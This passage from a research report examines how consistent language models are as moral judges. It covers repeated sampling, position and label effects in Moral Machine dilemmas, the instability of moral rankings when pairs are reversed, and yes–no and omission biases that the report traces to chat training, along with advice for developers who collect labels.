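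Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models in 2023, all now long out of date, and found different kinds of uncertainty. Six small models were unusually uncertain overall on the easy scenarios. Three of them, from OpenAI, were confident within each form of a question but contradicted themselves when the order of the options or the question template changed. The other three, from Google and the research group BigScience, were consistent across forms but unsure within each one. Most models were about as inconsistent on the easy scenarios as on the hard ones, which suggests that the inconsistency depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the question.

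The survey sampled only five replies per form for the easy scenarios. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give five identical replies 59% of the time, and will then appear to have no uncertainty. Small samples therefore make the measures understate uncertainty within forms and overstate contradiction between them.

Huang's much larger samples show the same imbalance in current models. For the typical configuration, the wording of the question accounted for about 90% of the variation in a model's ratings across equivalent forms, and random variation between repeats accounted for about 10%. The random share was highest, at 28%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low reasoning setting. These figures are for temperature 1, and the random share would be smaller at a lower temperature.

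### Repeated trials of model judges

Several researchers have tested whether a model asked to pick the better of two answers makes the same choice when asked again. Of these, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used the most repeats per question, asking GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. Only two of the 29 tasks were about ethics. The rest covered coding, maths, writing and similar subjects, so the results are evidence about model judges in general and only weak evidence about moral verdicts.

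On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same question. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate. This report instead uses repeat disagreement, the chance that two askings give different answers. An average flip rate of 13.6% implies a repeat disagreement between about 14% and 24%, depending on how the flips are spread over the questions. They were spread very unevenly. For half the questions, the flip rate was at most 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and it was 56% on the worst question.

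Two features of the design push these figures up. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank. The order of the two answers also changed at random between repeats, which would change the verdict of a judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Setting the temperature to 0 made the judges more consistent, but some variation remained. Hosted models can vary even at that setting because the computers that run them process requests in batches and round numbers slightly differently each time.

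Yagubyan recommends asking several times and taking a majority vote. On average, 11 repeats were enough to match the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. Voting reduces random noise, but it has the same limit as a low temperature. As the number of votes grows, the majority settles on whichever answer the model gives more often under that one wording, so an answer given 51% of the time looks as firm as one given 95% of the time. A developer who plans to ask 11 questions per label would learn more by spreading them over several equivalent forms.

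### What happens between the two askings

Although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names, some people may still have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent. Memory or practice could explain why answers were a little steadier between the second and third rounds, when 12% of verdicts reversed and the correlation rose to 0.74. But people whose answers were less steady may also have dropped out.

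A week had also passed for the participants, and even a few hours can affect moral judgments. Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017), in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, gave 60 people one set of dilemmas at 9 in the morning and a comparable set at 5 in the afternoon. The share who chose to sacrifice one person to save several hardly changed, but participants rated that choice as less acceptable in the afternoon. They also became more willing to act dishonestly in everyday situations. Because the two sets contained different dilemmas, the study can't show how many individuals would have reversed their verdict on the same dilemma.

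Two answers sampled from a model are independent draws from the same probabilities. The first answer doesn't affect the second, and no time passes between them, so they give a purer measure of uncertainty at one moment than any retest of a person.

A closer counterpart to the week's gap is a change in a hosted model that keeps its name. Scherrer and colleagues recorded the time of each request in case this happened during their survey. Huang found a case by sending matched questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. Anthropic says that it doesn't change a named model's weights or configuration, but that the software around the model can change, with minor effects.

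At the low reasoning setting, the model wrote out some working before its answer in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. With reasoning switched off, the effect of printed order on its answers roughly halved (from −0.176 to −0.091), though this estimate rests on only eleven matched groups of questions. The model's tendency to answer "no" whichever way the question was put stayed at −0.273. By August the model had also begun refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet. Huang couldn't identify the cause and found no announcement of a change.

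People's verdicts changed in ways that varied from person to person, whereas a change to a hosted model affects every answer it gives from then on. For a developer collecting labels, this creates a consistent difference between the June and August labels that averaging can't remove. Huang recommends repeating some of the old questions before merging data from different dates.

### People and models on one scale

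Huang also asked three models thousands of moral questions twice, in identical wording, days or weeks apart. People and models can therefore be compared by the share of verdicts that change when the same question is repeated later.

| Judge | Gap | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| People, not counting moves onto or off "Neither" | 6–8 days | 14% |
| People, if "Neither" became a random choice | 6–8 days | about 20% |
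| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | 3–14 days | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 4 weeks | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 2 weeks | 1.2% |

The second row adjusts the human figure because the models usually had to choose between two options, while people could also answer "Neither". If the 11% who answered "Neither" in one week but not the other had been forced to choose, and had chosen at random, half of them would have reversed. That brings the human figure to about 20%, and anyone who answered "Neither" both times would add a little more.

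At face value, one model was about as changeable as people and two were much steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures for other models judging Reddit posts, 4% to 13%, mostly fall in between. The comparison assumes that the dilemmas were equally difficult, but people and models judged different ones, and Huang's set included assisted dying and redistribution as well as sacrificial cases. It also assumes that temperature 1 is the right setting to compare with a person. Only 74% to 81% of the pairs had a readable verdict in both replies, and the remaining pairs might have been less stable.

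The human figure reflects both momentary doubt and the effects of whatever happened during the week. Sampling noise and any drift both contribute to the model figures. On average, though, the three models leaned the same way both times, so most of their changes were probably noise.

Even if all these assumptions held, a low figure wouldn't show that a model has a settled view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the steadiest of the three, but it also had the strongest yes–no bias of any configuration Huang tested. It often answered "no" both when asked if it approved of an act and when asked if it opposed it, so much of its consistency came from repeating the same word.

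## Swapping the order and labels of the options

Changing the order of the options can reveal that a judge always picks whichever comes second, which repeating the same question can't. This is easy to do because the wording of the options stays the same. It can reveal a *position effect*, a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears, or a *label effect*, a tendency to favor an option because of its label, such as "A" or "Case 1".

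### Self-driving cars in four layouts

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked the public whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned its dilemmas into text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. The models had to choose the better of two cases for each dilemma.

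Takemoto scored the answers with the original experiment's measure, the *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the chance that the model spares a young group minus the chance that it spares an elderly one, averaged over everything else that varies between dilemmas. A model that spares young groups 70% of the time and elderly groups 30% of the time scores +0.40, and a model whose choices don't depend on age scores zero. Most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human scores, though GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's.

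Oh and Demberg reran the experiment on Llama 2 and got almost identical results. Then they changed the layout. Here is one dilemma, shortened, in four versions:

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Case 1. The car drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red. Case 2. The car swerves into a barrier and kills its three younger passengers. |
| Tags reversed | Case 2. The car drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red. Case 1. The car swerves into a barrier and kills its three younger passengers. |
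| Stories exchanged | Case 1. The car swerves into a barrier and kills its three younger passengers. Case 2. The car drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red. |
| New tags | (A) The car drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red. (B) The car swerves into a barrier and kills its three younger passengers. |

A judge with a settled preference would spare the same people in all four versions. When the labels were reversed, Llama 2 strongly favoured "Case 1" whichever story had that label. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its scores were nearly a mirror image of the original ones.

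The mirror image was a puzzle, because a model that always answers (B) should score zero on everything. It can only seem to have preferences if the two options differ systematically, so Oh and Demberg counted what each one contained. In Takemoto's data, choosing the first case meant sparing the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 dilemmas about group size, or 75%. Other features were just as lopsided. From these counts, we can work out roughly what a model would score if it ignored the stories completely:

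| Preference | Always picks the first case | Always picks the second case | PaLM 2 in Takemoto's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group over smaller | +0.50 | −0.50 | Slightly favours the smaller group |
| Humans over pets | −0.51 | +0.51 | Favours humans |
| High status over low | +0.50 | −0.50 | Slightly favours low status |
| Fit over less fit | +0.49 | −0.49 | Mildly favours the less fit |
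| Women over men | −0.49 | +0.49 | Favours women |

PaLM 2 was the model furthest from human preferences, and all five of its preferences are in the direction that a bias toward the second case would produce. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that its choice would kill fewer people, even when that was false. A position or label effect could explain both the odd preferences and the false reasons, but this is a guess, and checking it would require knowing how often PaLM 2 chose each case.

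The imbalance matters much less when a model divides its answers evenly. Llama 2 chose the first case 53% of the time in the original layout, and a model choosing at random at that rate would score about 0.03 in either direction.

### Which findings survived

Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and tested more models on it. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose the second case at least 96% of the time, and their scores on many features fell to about zero. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, but these often differed substantially from the ones Takemoto reported. It was unclear whether the models had any preference about fitness or swerving.

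They then tested four open models with the layout changes on the balanced data. The first three rows below are imaginary judges, included to help interpret the real ones. Each figure is the share of dilemmas in which the judge's choice of whom to spare differed from its choice in the original layout.

| Judge | Tags reversed | Stories exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Decides by content | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the second story | 0% | 100% |
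| Always picks the tag "Case 2" | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% |

Mistral seems to choose by the position of the options. Oh and Demberg read its results as a preference for a particular label, but a judge that followed the label would also have changed its choice when only the tags moved, and Mistral rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to deciding by content. Oh and Demberg suspect that models are confused by the unfamiliar layout in which the second tag comes first. In a control test where one option killed nobody, printing (B) before (A) cut Llama's correct answers from 98% to 79%. Printing "Case 2" before "Case 1" did not reduce them, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

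The models ran at temperature 0.6, and these figures have no baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Changing only the punctuation between parts of the prompt altered 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so some of the smaller figures could be mostly noise.

Oh and Demberg also tested about 1,000 dilemmas for each feature, in which the two groups differed only in that feature. Averaged over seven changes to the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's choice changed in 16% of dilemmas about humans and pets, 22% of those about group size and 70% of those about gender. They counted a choice as changed unless three answers matched: the original, the altered prompt with "Case" tags and the altered prompt with letters. Random answers would therefore count as changed 75% of the time, not the 50% they used as a baseline. Compared with 75%, the model's choices about gender look nearly random,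 but its preferences for humans and for larger groups are clearly real.

Oh and Demberg's verdict that earlier conclusions "cannot be upheld" is therefore too sweeping. Takemoto's more specific claims, such as those about fitness, are in serious doubt, but the two broadest held up in the largest model tested with the layout changes. GPT-4 was not tested with them. The models are also old. Takemoto used versions from mid-2023, and the newest that Oh and Demberg tested came out in 2024.

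### Ranking wrongs in both orders

Newer models' moral judgments still depend on the order of the options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick without a reasoning step. The models read two one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour and answered "1" or "2" for the worse one. Each sentence broke one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The six sets of seven sentences ranged from severe to mild, and each set gave 21 pairs, which were all shown in both orders.

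Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the model, so the same prompt always gave the same probabilities. Any difference between the two orders is therefore due to the order, not noise.

The test was for *transitivity*, which requires that a judge who finds A worse than B, and B worse than C, also finds A worse than C. When a judge's choices violate this, no ranking from worst to least bad can describe them all.

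Reversing the pairs changed the ranking or which choices broke transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of five models and six sets. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets.

Most individual verdicts may well have survived the reversal, even though the rankings of 26 sets changed. A ranking of seven items rests on 21 pairwise choices, and it changes if just one of them crosses 50%. If each choice had only a 9% chance of crossing, independently of the others, about 86% of sets would still change, which is almost exactly the share that did.

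Some changes were drastic, though. In one set, Grok ranked a woman swerving to run over a squirrel as the worst act in the original order. In the reversed order, it ranked that act sixth out of seven, and the worst was a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he saw his date. Eating pizza off a dead body went from second worst to least bad.

A strong position effect could produce a reversal like Grok's without violating transitivity. If the items in each pair appear in the order of a fixed list, a model that always answers "1" will rank everything in list order, which is transitive. Reversing the order within each pair will produce the opposite ranking, which is also transitive.

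When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, in line with the most common human view. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging can also hide the effect of order. If a model calls X worse than Y with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.15 in the other, the average of 0.55 looks like a mild, steady preference, which the model didn't show in either order.

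Wasson and colleagues are only partly right to call the averaged ranking an artifact. They averaged over the two orders, which removes a known bias, and at the same time over the six sets, which blends different questions. Averaging over order within each set would have shown whether any stable rankings remained. Human raters had also scored the physical harms as worse than the disloyal acts in every set, so the averaged ranking may partly reflect how bad the particular acts were.

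### Which end of the list people favour

The order of options affects people's answers too. Survey researchers call a tendency to choose early options *primacy* and a tendency to choose late ones *recency*. Which one appears depends largely on how the options are presented. According to Duffy's summary in *Response Order Effects*, people tend to choose the options at the top of a printed list but the last ones when an interviewer reads them out.

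Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed a psychological explanation for why the order of options affects answers. People reading the options think most about the first ones and may settle for one that seems good enough. People hearing the options have little time to think about each before the next arrives, so they have the most time to consider the last one. Krosnick and Alwin tested this theory on a 1984 American survey that gave different people the options in different orders.

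The largest body of evidence comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook et al., 2007), which analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. All the questions had two options, like most of the moral dilemmas put to models. When order affected the answers, it mostly favoured the option heard last (a recency effect). These effects were more common when the question was hard to understand, when the options were full sentences and when the question came late in a long interview.

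The size of the effect is less clear. Schwarz and Hippler (1991), in *Response Alternatives*, write that order "can greatly influence the obtained results", but Holbrook et al. note that past studies of such questions found primacy effects, recency effects or no effect. Most of these questions were also about everyday opinions, so the results are little evidence of how much people's answers to a written moral dilemma would change if its two options were swapped.

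### Whether models share people's survey habits

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* that language models favoured options late in a list. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey whose topics include which acts are morally justifiable. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each altered form. Every model chose the first answer on the scale more often when it moved to the end of the list. The increase ranged from 5% to about twentyfold, and was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had expected the models to favour early options because models receive the options as text, and people reading a list tend to favour the early ones.

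Rupprecht and colleagues compare this to people answering aloud. The resemblance may be superficial, since a model, unlike a person on the telephone, can refer back to every option when it answers. Their reversal of the options may also mix the effects of position and label. Each answer keeps its number in their example prompt, but they describe the method as reassigning the numbers.

They also made changes that shouldn't affect people, such as typos. Replacing letters at random or with those on neighbouring keys changed the models' answers more than swapping two letters did. Rewriting the whole question usually changed them more than substituting synonyms. They relied on earlier research for the view that typos don't change people's answers, and didn't test people on the altered questions.

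A question counts as stable only if the 25 altered runs give exactly the same spread of answers as the 25 original runs. Reversing the options left the spread unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and on none for the smallest Llama model. This measure is very strict. If a model gave one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the form, two batches of 25 would match exactly only about 19% of the time. Small models gave more varied answers to repeated questions, so the finding that larger models are more robust may partly reflect noise.

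Rupprecht and colleagues extended an earlier experiment that tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on opinion-poll questions. When the form of a question changed, those models' answers sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from people's, and scrambled letters or typos often shifted them too. Reversing the options shifted the answers of the two smaller Llama 2 models one way and those of the versions trained for chat the other way. Where typos had a clear effect on both versions, the effect averaged 68% larger after chat training, which included training on human preferences.

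The models whose answers best matched American public opinion did not reliably react to changes of form as people do. This matters for comparisons that borrow human data from another study, like Takemoto's, because a model can agree with the average person under one layout and still respond quite differently from people when the layout changes.

### What asking in both orders repairs

The usual remedy for position effects is to ask every question in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge with no position effect would call X worse than Y 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and a position effect then multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 4. With X first, the odds become 6 to 1, and the judge chooses X 86% of the time. With X second, they become 0.375 to 1, and it chooses X 27% of the time. Asking in only one order would therefore show a strong preference for either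 X or Y, depending on the order. The average is 56%, which is still above 50% and close to the true 60%.

The repair gets worse as the position effect gets stronger:

| Preference for X without a position effect | Odds multiplied for the first option | X first | X second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 86% | 27% | 56% |
| 90% | 4 | 97% | 69% | 83% |
| 60% | 20 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| 90% | 20 | 99% | 31% | 65% |

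In each row, the average favors the option the judge prefers but understates the preference. A strong enough position effect makes even a firm view look like indecision, and a judge that always picks the first option scores 50% on every pair. Researchers can catch both problems by reporting the gap between the two orders alongside the average.

At temperature 0, a model chooses the same option in both orders only when its odds in favour of that option are larger than the factor by which position multiplies them. If that factor is 4, its preference for the option, apart from position, must be above 80%. A developer who kept only the labels on which both orders agree would remove the ones that position decided, but would also remove the close calls, so a model trained on the remaining labels would see mostly easy cases.

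The example also assumes that position affects every pair equally. If a judge favours the second option only when the first describes something gruesome, averaging the two orders won't cancel the bias, because it depends on content as well as position. A bias toward a particular word, such as a habit of answering "no", also stays in the average however the options are ordered.

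## Reversing a yes–no question

Researchers have to reverse a question to detect a habit of answering "no", because a judge with that habit will say "no" to both "Would you report this?" and "Would you keep quiet about it?". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put reversed questions to both people and models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The paper, which appeared earlier as the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, is the main matched comparison for this kind of change.

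Cheung and colleagues tested for two biases. *Omission bias* is a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. *Yes–no bias* is a tendency to answer "no" (or "yes") regardless of which course of action that answer supports. Psychologists had known about omission bias in people for decades. In *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) reproduced a classic 1991 demonstration of it with 313 participants.

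### One story in four versions

The usual dilemmas don't separate these biases. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you push the man in front of the trolley?" declines to act, obeys a rule against killing and uses the word "no". *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes part of this problem: in standard sacrificial dilemmas, saving the most people always requires action, so a preference for inaction looks like respect for moral rules.

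Separating the biases requires four versions of each story. In an invented example, you discover that a colleague has faked a safety test, and a report to the regulator is ready. In one telling, the report goes out only if you send it. In the other, a computer will send it at midnight unless you stop it. Each telling is paired once with a question and once with its reverse, which gives the four versions.

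| What happens by default, and the question | Judge who wants the regulator told | Judge who wants it kept quiet | Pure omission bias | Pure bias toward "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report stays put. "Do you send it?" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Report stays put. "Do you hold it back?" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report goes out. "Do you stop it?" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Report goes out. "Do you let it go?" | Yes | No | Yes | No |

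Every column is different, so the four answers show which kind of judge gave them. Real judges mix these tendencies, and the same table can be used to measure the mixture. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the four questions 30%, 50%, 20% and 60% of the time. On average it answers "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40%, a yes–no bias of 20 percentage points toward "no". Its answers leave things as they are 70%, 50%, 80% and 60% of the time. That averages 65%, against 35% for acting, so its omission bias is 30 points. The regulator hears about the fake test 55% of the time, and this slight lean toward reporting is the only part of the model's behaviour that concerns the moral question.

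A researcher who asked only "Do you send it?" and "Do you stop it?" would get "no" 75% of the time and measure an omission bias of 50 points, which is the actual omission bias plus the bias toward "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from such pairs, such as whether you would have a friend put down an injured deer and whether you would stop the friend from doing it. A model that always answered "no" would get the benchmark's worst possible score for omission bias.

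Reversing the question leaves the story unchanged, so a yes–no bias is a contradiction. But exchanging the defaults changes what the person in the story does, so someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it can decline to act in both versions without inconsistency. Omission bias is an error only if outcomes are all that matter, or if the person judging would reject the preference on reflection.

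### What people and models chose

The first study compared its 285 American participants with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models sometimes gave advice and sometimes answered as if they were research participants. The study used 22 problems of two kinds (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, including cases about assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

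In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. Dolan reports that this held whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This weakens the most natural defence of the models, which is that they were simply following moral rules.

The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, and inaction turns out to matter there too. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the figures, along with those for the reversed questions:

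| Measure | People | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it required acting | About half the time | About half the time |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing | About half the time | 99.25% on average |
| Gap between "yes" and "no" answers | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model |

The altruistic option requires action in the first row and inaction in the second, such as staying in a job you hate because it helps many people. A model that only favored altruism would choose the altruistic option in both rows, while one that only favored inaction would choose it in the second row but rarely in the first. The models seem to have both preferences at similar strength, so the two cancel in the first row and combine in the second. Their extra altruism is therefore partly a preference for leaving things as they are, and a study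 that used only problems like those in the second row would have greatly exaggerated it.

In a preregistered second study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "no" sometimes supported acting and sometimes supported not acting. The models still showed omission bias after the rewording, so a habit of saying "no" can't account for all of it. But most of the models also had that habit, and their advice changed with the wording of the question. According to the preprint, GPT-4o was the exception. The human participants showed no bias toward "no".

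The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and replaced the research dilemmas with everyday ones adapted from "Am I the Asshole?" posts on Reddit, the kind van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Dolan mentions helping a roommate and choosing between a partner and friends. In an example from 404 Media's account, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Someone who answers "no" to both has advised staying on the call in the first case and leaving it in the second. The models again showed both biases, and people showed neither.

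The 4.6-point gap for people and the 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models come from 404 Media's description of these Reddit cases. If "yes" and "no" support each course equally often, a gap of 4.6 points is a 52–48 split between the two words, and 33.7 points is a 67–33 split. By the same reasoning as with the disease problem, the gap is also the minimum flip rate, so the most biased model must have given conflicting verdicts on at least a third of its question pairs. The least biased model's gap was about twice the human gap, much closer to people's than to the most biased model's, so at the lower end the models differ from people in degree.

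The title of Cheung and colleagues' paper describes the biases as "amplified," which is accurate for omission bias in the research dilemmas, where the models showed a stronger form of the bias people have. It is less accurate for the other results. In the Reddit cases, people had no measurable omission bias to amplify, and people did not show the models' yes–no bias in any of the studies. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models would get a stronger version of one human tendency, plus an inconsistency that the raters didn't have.

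### Chat training as the source

If people don't have a yes–no bias, the models must have picked it up from something other than people's moral opinions. The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source. The *pretrained* model had only learned to predict text. Meta had trained the second version further, or *fine-tuned* it, for use as a chatbot. Other researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on people's answers in psychology experiments so that it would imitate participants. The chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not.

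All three versions share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone did not produce the biases. Centaur was fine-tuned without acquiring them, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce them either. That leaves something specific to chat training as the explanation, though Cheung and colleagues rightly describe their result as only "some evidence" for this.

The before-and-after comparison covered only one family of models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models had similar biases, but neither company offers the public the pretrained versions needed to repeat the test. Chat training also has several parts. Developers typically train a model to imitate example conversations, then adjust it toward the replies that raters prefer, and along the way teach it to decline harmful requests. Comparing the model before and after all of this can't show which step caused the biases. This matters when choosing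 between human raters and model labelers, because only the preference step uses their comparisons, and changing the raters won't help if the example conversations caused the biases.

Another possibility is that the pretrained model already leaned toward "no" and chat training only made it more decisive. Suppose a pretrained model says "no" to a balanced set of questions 55% of the time, a 10-point gap between "no" and "yes" that a small test could easily miss. Its odds of "no" are 1.22 to 1. If training raises those odds to the fifth power, much as a low temperature would, the model says "no" 73% of the time and the gap grows to 46 points.

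There is some evidence that preference training makes models firmer. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) reports that, in Scherrer and colleagues' survey, most models were unsure about the ambiguous scenarios, but four large commercial models trained extensively on human preferences chose firmly, kept to their choices across question forms, and largely agreed with one another. This finding is equally consistent with training that strengthens weak leanings and training that adds new preferences. Since these four models were both firm and consistent across question forms, firmness doesn't have to come with a yes–no bias.

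Centaur is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may have learned not to favour "no" from its training data, which came from people without that bias. It also isn't a reliable stand-in for people in general. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, caution against using models, including Centaur, as simulated participants. When they slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, models' ratings became less similar to people's, to a degree that varied by model.

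Maier's explanation, as Dolan quotes it, is that companies trained the models toward what they and their users considered good chatbot behaviour, and that this "induced the biases". Raters who are consistent themselves could let this happen because they usually see a reply to only one question. "No, don't leave the call" may be sensible advice, and so may "No, don't stay on the call", and only someone who reads both can see the contradiction. Raters might also find a cautious "no" more responsible than an equally defensible "yes", and so reward the word without intending to. Cheung and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but it supports Maier's recommendation. Developers should test models on pairs of reversed questions, because ratings of single replies can't reveal the problem.

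### Forced answers and real advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely ask for a one-word answer, so a test that forces a "yes" or "no" may measure the effect of the format more than the advice. Cheung and colleagues partly address this problem, since their models showed the biases both when giving advice and when playing a participant. Their Reddit cases also resemble what people really ask, and the forum's own question is a yes–no question.

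Users often ask chatbots yes–no questions too. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat chatbots as authorities on personal matters, with questions such as "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" They found that this behaviour became more common between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use. If one person asks "Should I quit?" and another in the same position asks "Should I stay?", their questions form a reversed pair.

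Tests that force a "yes" or "no" differ from real use, where a model can reply without choosing. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that when GPT-4o was asked 1,000 times for advice on whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, it said "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%. In 26.1% of replies, it discussed the difficulty of the choice without giving a clear answer, compared with only 9.2% when the question was about pushing the man. A forced format turns such replies into a "yes" or "no" that the model might never have given a user, which could create some of the bias.

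Huang tested newer models without an answer format. Each model read a dilemma and its two possible courses of action, then said in its own words what it would do. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of replies, and a separate model could identify the choice with almost no ambiguity. So a model can give a clear decision without a "yes" or "no", and when it answers freely it has no answer word to favour. However, Huang's prompts named both courses, while real users often name only one. The yes–no bias may well shrink in free conversation, but it may not disappear when the user's question leans one way. Omission bias concerns what the model recommends, so leaving out the answer words wouldn't remove it.

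The 2025 paper left open whether biased advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic. Donations were about the same in all three groups. This is mildly reassuring about users, at least for a single decision about money, but not about training labels, which affect the next model without persuading anyone.

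### Whether newer models still do it

All four models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old. Lee and colleagues add that thirteen paired dilemmas and a few model families provide too little data for reliable estimates of individual models. The 9.8 and 33.7 points are best read as a rough range for chatbots of that time.

Some newer models still have the yes–no bias. Huang tested ten of them on twenty dilemmas, drawn partly from Cheung and colleagues' set. On the measure closest to theirs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a gap of 91 points toward "no", which corresponds to saying "no" about 19 times in 20. The gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 74 points. Huang flags both figures because some replies had no readable verdict. The questions also used "approve" and "oppose" in place of doing and not doing, so the results don't establish that the bias trebled. Other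 new models had almost no gap. GPT-5.6 Luna's was 8 points, which chance could explain, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes".

For omission bias, the most recent evidence comes from questions about policy and purchases. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on more than 7,500 queries, many of them related to climate. Asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models said "yes" to 70% of plans already in place and 34% of new ones, a gap of 36 points. If the two kinds of plan were otherwise alike, the models chose to leave things as they were 68% of the time, while splitting their answers almost evenly between "yes" and "no". That is close to the pure omission column of the table above. However, an existing plan has a track record and money already spent on it, which are fair reasons to continue, and no people answered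 the same questions. The result suggests that newer models still favor inaction, but it doesn't show whether they still do so more than people.

Luna's small gap doesn't prove that the verdict is settled. Reversing the question switches each verdict between "yes" and "no", which changes its wording, usually its position on the page, and whether it endorses the proposal. These changes can have opposite effects that cancel out.

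## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

Reversing a question can reveal a contradiction but can't show what caused it, because the answer word, its position in the prompt and the verdict all change together.

The omission-bias benchmark from Lee and colleagues has a similar problem, since "no" always means leaving things alone. One of the models they tested, Gemma 3 12B, answered "no" to both questions in 55% of the 218 pairs and "yes" to both in 1%. The 55% is its omission-bias score, but the 54-point difference between the two figures is also its yes–no gap.

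To separate the possible causes, Huang changed the question and the answer format while keeping each story fixed. The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each a model with one reasoning setting, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Each of the twenty dilemmas sets an action with better overall results against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and killing a tyrant.

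### Two numbers from a reversed pair

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the course with better results. Let p₊ be the chance that the model sides with that course when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the chance when it takes a "no". Huang combines them in two ways:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, is the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is the bias. If a model answers "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 80% of the time, then z is 0.10 and b is −0.50. The model slightly favors the course, and it answers "no" 50 percentage points more often than "yes". The bias b is the yes–no gap from the previous section, with a negative sign when "no" is more common. A judge with a settled view has a b of zero, and one that always answers "no" has a z of zero and a b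 of −1.

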